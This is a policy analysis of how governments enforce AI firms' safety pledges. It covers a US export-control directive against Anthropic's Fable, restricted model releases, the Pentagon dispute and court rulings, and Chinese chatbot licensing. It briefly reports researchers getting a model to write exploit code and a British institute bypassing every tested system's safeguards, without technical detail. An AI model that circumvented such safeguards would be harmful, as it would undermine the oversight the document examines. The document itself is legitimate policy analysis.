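The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the test is sensible because a model adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

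The directive also hurt the government. The NSA had been using Mythos and lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June officials let about 100 organisations use Mythos again, four days before they lifted the controls on Fable. Officials may have restored Mythos first because the government and its partners needed it, though vetted users were also less likely than the public to misuse a model.

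Anthropic made concessions before Fable returned to the market. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and significant computing power. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These pledges were voluntary in that no law required them, but Anthropic made them while its best product was off the market.

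The directive was a poor way to enforce a testing pledge, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable and lost the model anyway. A penalty encourages cooperation only if firms that cooperate are less likely to suffer it. Suppose a directive would cost a firm 500, and the firm sees a 50% chance of one if it refuses testing and a 30% chance if it agrees. Agreeing then saves the firm 100 on average, and would save it 250 if agreement ruled out a directive. Officials could not sensibly guarantee that, since someone may discover a serious danger after release, but they could publish what kinds of discovery would make them act.

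### OpenAI limits its release

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small, government-approved group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

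OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. It had expected to stagger the launch but not to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company wrote that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The White House reportedly cleared a wider launch after more testing (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026), and the public got the model on 9 July.

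OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. This is partly true, because it had begun showing officials the model before the directive against Anthropic. But when OpenAI agreed to the limits, Fable had been offline for two weeks and nobody outside the negotiations knew when it would return, so OpenAI could see the possible consequences of refusing without being threatened. In July, Google also said it had given the government early access to a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

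Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote two critics who thought the government was already licensing AI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that this informal system had no consistent rules. OpenAI and Anthropic could not read the criteria or appeal against a refusal, as firms usually can with an ordinary licence, and both asked the administration for a settled process.

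### The senators' objections and the administration's defence

On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, sent the administration nine questions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but objected that the standards were opaque and that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated for eighteen days out of public view. They asked which laws the government was relying on, how a company could appeal, whether independent experts could help design the tests, and how officials recorded any model changes they had requested informally. Without such records, the public cannot learn whether officials asked a firm to strengthen its safeguards or to weaken them.

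The senators' main practical argument was that unpredictable rules would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the directive against Anthropic. Other events could have moved the price, so this is weak evidence. The broader argument is more convincing, because a hospital or bank that may lose its AI model overnight has good reason to keep another supplier.

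The administration defended its actions on national security grounds. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A person familiar with OpenAI's talks told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because it had decided to regulate more heavily. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. This is a reasonable case for a short delay, especially for a model that can find flaws faster than companies can repair them, but it doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish its criteria for imposing a delay.

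### The framework the public cannot read

In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework required by the June order and submitted edits. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials briefed those three and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them that the framework would stay private (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

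The White House gave no public reason for keeping the framework secret. It declined to comment to Axios and didn't answer when Semafor asked why. The June order classifies the benchmark but doesn't require officials to either publish or withhold the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) observed.

The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when 28 organisations from left and right asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials have released any of it since. The White House published the Joint Commitment that AI firms signed later that month, so the public could read the firms' promises to the government but not the government's rules for reviewing their models.

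The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They granted that officials might need to keep some parts of the framework secret, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, a concern that Stigler's theory supports. Three leading developers had edited the rules, while smaller competitors could not read them. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it. Some firms may also stay out of the reviews because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, and the government would then not review their models.

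### What Britain publishes

The British government set up its own institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like CAISI, it depends on firms' consent to test unreleased models, and it has no power to block a release. The government also wants to do business with these firms. In 2025 it signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services. Even so, the institute has published findings that reflect badly on developers. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

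The joint reports of 2024 gave more detail about individual models. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with other models in areas such as hacking and biology, so readers could judge how much more capable the two new models were.

Results like these can help outsiders check a firm's own safety judgements. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities, and the safeguards it promises depend on the rating. In June 2026 it said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, did not reach its "critical" level for hacking, according to Axios. If a firm underrated a model so that it could avoid stronger safeguards, published tests by someone else could reveal that the rating was too low.

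Publishing test results is a limited check. The 2024 reports appeared after the firms had released both models, so the public could not use them to object beforehand. A firm may also agree more readily to published tests of its model's abilities than of its safeguards, because it may welcome a report that the model is alarmingly capable as advertising and be less pleased with one that finds its safeguards weak.

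| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could see that a firm had broken a testing promise | The firm and officials | The firm and officials, with some evidence in public reports |
| Who could punish it | The Commerce Department, if export controls apply | Nobody directly |
| Who could waive the punishment | The same department and the White House | There is no formal penalty to waive |
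| What the state wanted | Secure models, early access for its own agencies and a lead over China | Warning of dangers, and AI firms' help with public services |

### What secrecy protects

Some details of government tests should stay secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so the model may score well because it has seen the answers. These risks justify hiding individual test questions and attack methods, but not who decides, how long a review may take or how a firm can appeal.

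A stronger argument for confidentiality is that testing depends on candour. Firms give CAISI models without safeguards and discuss weaknesses that they haven't repaired. They might share less if they expected it to be made public, which is also the argument for keeping INPO's ratings confidential. Firms do accept some publication by the British institute, but they may do so more readily because Britain cannot take an American firm's model off the American market. CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the directive against Anthropic, so a firm has more reason to fear what its testers find. Keeping the results from the public doesn't remove that fear, because the officials who could act on them can still read them.

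Secrecy also lets firms choose which findings people hear about. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The statement may well be true, but it came from the company selling the model. If the researchers had found the safeguards weak, Anthropic would have had little reason to announce it.

Close ties can make a pledge much less credible even if government testers are very good. In the earlier example, keeping a pledge costs a firm 100 and punishment would cost it 500. Suppose testers detect 90% of breaches, but officials forgive 80% of those because they want the firm's models for their own agencies. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.2 × 500 = 90, which is less than 100, so the firm breaks the pledge. Now suppose the testers publish their findings, and customers who read about a breach withdraw business worth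 50 whatever officials decide. This adds 0.9 × 50 = 45, for a total of 135, so the firm keeps its pledge.

The government could get most of this benefit by publishing a short notice for each model it tests. The notice could give the dates of access, the kinds of danger the testers looked for, whether the firm's safeguards met the standard it had promised, and whether officials asked for changes. It could leave out test questions and attack methods, and appear only after the firm had fixed any flaws. Firms might be somewhat less open with testers as a result. But refusing to take part would also be risky for them after June 2026, so the government can probably risk asking for more disclosure than it did in 2024.

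## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up two limits on how the military could use its models. When the company refused, officials tried to shut it out of defence work. In this case, a government partner punished a firm for keeping its commitments. The Commerce Department later pressed Anthropic for stronger safeguards, although the Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions.

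### Promises that OpenAI and Google relaxed

Other developers had already loosened similar promises. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. It then removed that phrase but kept a narrower rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted a few broad principles that users could easily apply, and that the old ban seemed to rule out worthwhile projects, such as work on software security with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

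In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

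Neither firm said that officials had asked for the change. Both had a commercial reason to make it. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The prospect of such work may have been enough to make the firms drop their pledges without any threat, but outsiders could not have distinguished this from a sincere change of mind about China.

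### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company.

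Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for the public. They let agencies analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, for example, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk when it granted the clearance or signed the agreement.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals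 too.

The law permits a great deal under the phrase "all lawful uses". American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A firm that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore promises the public nothing beyond what the law already requires, and it leaves the government's own lawyers to interpret that law, often in secret.

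Dario Amodei explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. He argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Better models might remove the objection to weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

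Lin found that both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an agency had used Claude to profile Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

The pledge could therefore fail in two ways, which differ in who would notice:

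| | Anthropic drops the limits | The Pentagon ignores the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could see the breach | Anyone who learned the new contract terms | The Pentagon and perhaps its contractors |
| Who could punish it | Customers, staff and investors | Anthropic, if it found out |
| Who could waive the punishment | No single body | Anthropic |
| What the state wanted | An end to the limits | No company able to object |

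Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is good evidence that it would not openly drop its limits on military use, but it provides no evidence that the Pentagon had been obeying them.

### The ultimatum

Relations worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

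Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have had to ask a company for permission.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the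 limits.

These threats were hard to reconcile, because officials who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying them. A government may reasonably consider a supplier both useful and unreliable, but that is a reason to look for a replacement, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers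 later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

Michael set out the formal reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the designations official the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the designations rested on separate legal authorities. The differences between the laws largely explain how it could win one case and lose the other:

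| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final item in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A broader class of information technology |
| Who reviews a designation | In this case, a federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
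| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Officials more often apply the "supply-chain risk" label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Congress passed the older law because it worried that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems.

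### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same measures regardless of the speech.

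Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that a "potentially manageable" risk had become unacceptable partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

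The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was conduct rather than speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. This argument is serious because Anthropic refused and spoke out on the same day, so timing alone can't show which one provoked the punishment. But the government's lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic punishment. If so, its refusal to sign can't fully explain the punishment.

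Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The technical case against the company had narrowed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of future updates. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

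Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work. Regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, because she objected only to the punishment it had imposed beyond the loss of the contract.

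### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

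Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Their reading of the 2018 law runs as follows:

1. Under the law, a risk exists if "any person" could "manipulate" how a product works and thereby "deny" the government the use of it.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and can change what it refuses in each new version.
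3. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Claude would not perform when needed.
4. Anthropic's motives are irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever, so Anthropic would continue to shape the models the Pentagon used. They also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem.

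The majority excused Hegseth's failure to give advance notice because it concluded that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic had later received the evidence, responded and lost its request for reconsideration. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

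The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary". The Bot Mutiny account quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagree about motive, partly because Lin was also judging the public posts by Trump and Hegseth, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion. But both designations drew on Michael's memo, in which he complained at length about Anthropic's public statements.

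The majority's reading has some support in the text, since the phrase "otherwise manipulate" does not mention malice. But it is so broad that the Pentagon could use it against any leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, by Frazier (2026), criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

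### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so read the law as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

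Henderson also wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". Under her reading, the Pentagon could still reject a supplier whose terms it disliked, but officials could not use a law against sabotage to do so.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

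The case was still open in November, and for now the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

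The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war or cut the department's budget, but the public cannot vote out Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a danger even if it does not intend sabotage.

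Someone who approves of Anthropic's particular limits could still accept this argument, because they might object if another supplier forbade the use of its model to defend an ally, or changed its mind during a war. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such terms "reverse regulation". It accepts that restrictions on use are usually legal and common, but objects to private firms deciding basic questions of privacy and national security.

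Anthropic agreed with part of this. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The company claimed a right to refuse to sell its product for two purposes, which the Pentagon could still pursue with other tools.

Accountability also works poorly when the public cannot see what officials do. Voters could not judge the NSA's warrantless surveillance while it was secret, and few would know if an agency had used Claude to build profiles of Americans. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that bans or expressly permits such uses, which would have more democratic authority than a contract term. Until it does, the accountability argument supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, but gives much less support to punishing Anthropic for refusing.

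### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. The published wording barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman admitted the company had rushed the deal.

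OpenAI also kept some technical safeguards. It said it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. He was not a neutral judge, and OpenAI's arrangement had one advantage, which is that a developer that runs the filters may be able to detect or block some misuse. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov.

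The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that advantage insecure. The majority's idea of manipulating a product to "deny" its function covers a filter controlled by the supplier at least as well as it covers Anthropic's contract terms. OpenAI is probably safe while the Pentagon is content with its filters, so its safeguards depend on officials continuing to tolerate them.

Other firms appear to have kept fewer limits on military use. In February, xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems and announced no limits like Anthropic's. Google agreed in April to allow use for any lawful government purpose, according to press reports. Its agreement reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. This statement could embarrass officials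 who ignored it, but Google would have trouble enforcing it.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic made this estimate as the plaintiff, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then.

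Some of the harm came from uncertainty. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. The Justice Department later told the court that the designation under the older law did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing military software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Such assurances may not be enough for contractors. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

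A threat of this kind works like a bribe in the earlier inequality, because the firm gains by dropping its pledge if that lets it avoid a punishment. The firm in the earlier example saved 100 by breaking its pledge but faced an expected penalty of 250. If the government threatens it with a loss of 500 for keeping the pledge, and the firm sees a 50% chance of that loss, breaking the pledge gains it another 250. The total gain of 350 exceeds the penalty, so the firm breaks its pledge. If the firm expects a court to cut that chance to 25%, the total gain falls to 225 and the firm keeps its pledge.

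Anthropic may have expected the courts to help, or valued its reputation with staff and customers more than the lost business. It may also have meant what it said. Whatever its mix of motives, its refusal is unusually strong evidence that it would keep its limits on military use, because it knew about the Pentagon's threat before it refused. The refusal isn't evidence that it would keep all its promises, since that same week it dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development.

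### What it achieved and what other firms learned

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because other developers were ready to supply it. Qwest's refusal to hand over call records had the same weakness. But Anthropic made the question public. Without the dispute, OpenAI would have faced less pressure to add its term on domestic surveillance, and few people outside the industry would have heard of "all lawful uses". The limits that survived were the ones voters could easily understand, as Culpepper's work on quiet politics would suggest. Anthropic gave up most of the others in private negotiations.

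The case partly supports David Sacks's view that the country can do without any single AI developer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and he soon signed them. But the government's attitude softened after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Within two weeks, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and the press reported that the NSA had begun to use the model. Anthropic had more leverage when it had a model its rivals could not yet match, but the Pentagon still did not withdraw the designation.

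Other suppliers may decide to settle disagreements with the Pentagon quietly. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors could become more careful about publicising their disputes. That would make pledges harder to check, because the public might not learn when a firm had agreed to drop one.

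The two rulings differ sharply on how much business a firm could lose by keeping a promise to limit military use. By Lin's reasoning, the firm may lose the Pentagon's business, but officials can't punish it further for defending the promise in public. The D.C. Circuit's majority would also let the Pentagon exclude the firm from other contractors' defence work. A firm that sells little to the military could survive either result, but one that relies on defence contractors for much of its revenue would have good reason not to make the promise.

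## China: safety commitments where the state licenses AI services

The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from defence work, but the company could still sell Claude to other customers. Chinese developers depend on the state for more than contracts, because they need its approval before offering a chatbot to the public in China. Officials could therefore punish a broken safety pledge by closing a firm's main business. But approval depends mostly on what the chatbot says, and much less on whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

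### How a chatbot gets approved

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued rules on generative AI with other agencies in July 2023. A firm that offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file a report with its local cyberspace office. The national CAC then makes the final decision. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the process to licensing and counts 302 services that had completed it by the end of 2024. Another 105 services only had to register locally because they used models that had already passed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

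Industry helped to weaken these rules before they took effect. The April 2023 draft required every provider to pass an assessment and to use only "true and accurate" training data. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and some government research institutes objected, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site. Three months later the CAC limited the assessment to services that could influence the public, and asked providers only to take effective measures to improve their data. The rules also leave out models that a firm uses internally or offers only abroad.

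*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out what firms must test. It is formally a recommendation, but firms have to follow it because it supports the filing process. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the main pass marks. At least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it should refuse. An automated scan of a tenth of the training data must find more than 98% of that sample compliant.

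The CAC's standards for acceptable answers are partly political. An earlier version of the requirements, from February 2024, listed 31 risks in five categories, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Some of these risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, would worry regulators in any country. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the document, points out that others concern answers about China's political system and history. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that such standards enforce the Communist Party's control of information in the name of safety.

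The 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, but set no pass mark for them. A 90% pass mark would be a poor safeguard against such risks anyway, because a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon once in 1,000 answers would score 99.9%.

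### Seventeen firms and a ministry's alliance

In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China published voluntary AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the alliance takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and that officials from the ministry's think tank, CAICT, have led its working groups. This arrangement is close to corporatism, with the state by far the stronger party.

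The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. State-owned China Mobile also signed, as did an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. In the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each firm promised to:

1. appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and set "realistic safety risk baselines"
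2. test models before releasing or updating them, with red-teaming
3. protect training data and users' data
4. secure the hardware and software that models run on, and plan for incidents
5. tell the public what its models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry
6. research the dangers of new uses such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings

The Chinese commitments largely resemble the promises firms made in Seoul, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them. They go further on data security and include safety measures for open-source models. But they contain no promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge. Singer suggests such a limit would have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to reassure technology firms after its earlier crackdown.

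The alliance's working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says their recommendations formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese firm may therefore take a pledge it signs more seriously than an American firm would, because the pledge's terms may later become law.

### What firms have shown about compliance

In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories reported how they had carried out the commitments. These reports are not an independent check, because the firms wrote them and CAICT, which had helped organise the pledge, collected them. A new version of the alliance's commitments appeared the same month, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from the new version. DeepSeek may have lost interest, but the document may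 have been only a plan for the alliance's future work, in which case DeepSeek's absence means little.

CAICT also tests models. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT's tests have found high risks, but it usually withholds the models' names. It later found that most of the coding models it examined lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This is a frank finding for a state think tank to publish, but customers can't avoid careless developers if CAICT doesn't identify them.

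Chinese developers have generally published less than American ones about how they would handle a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five firms, all American, with fuller safety frameworks, but rates even those as weak. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but the Chinese signatories had not done so when AI Frontiers assessed them in 2025. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese framework, along with tests of models against it.

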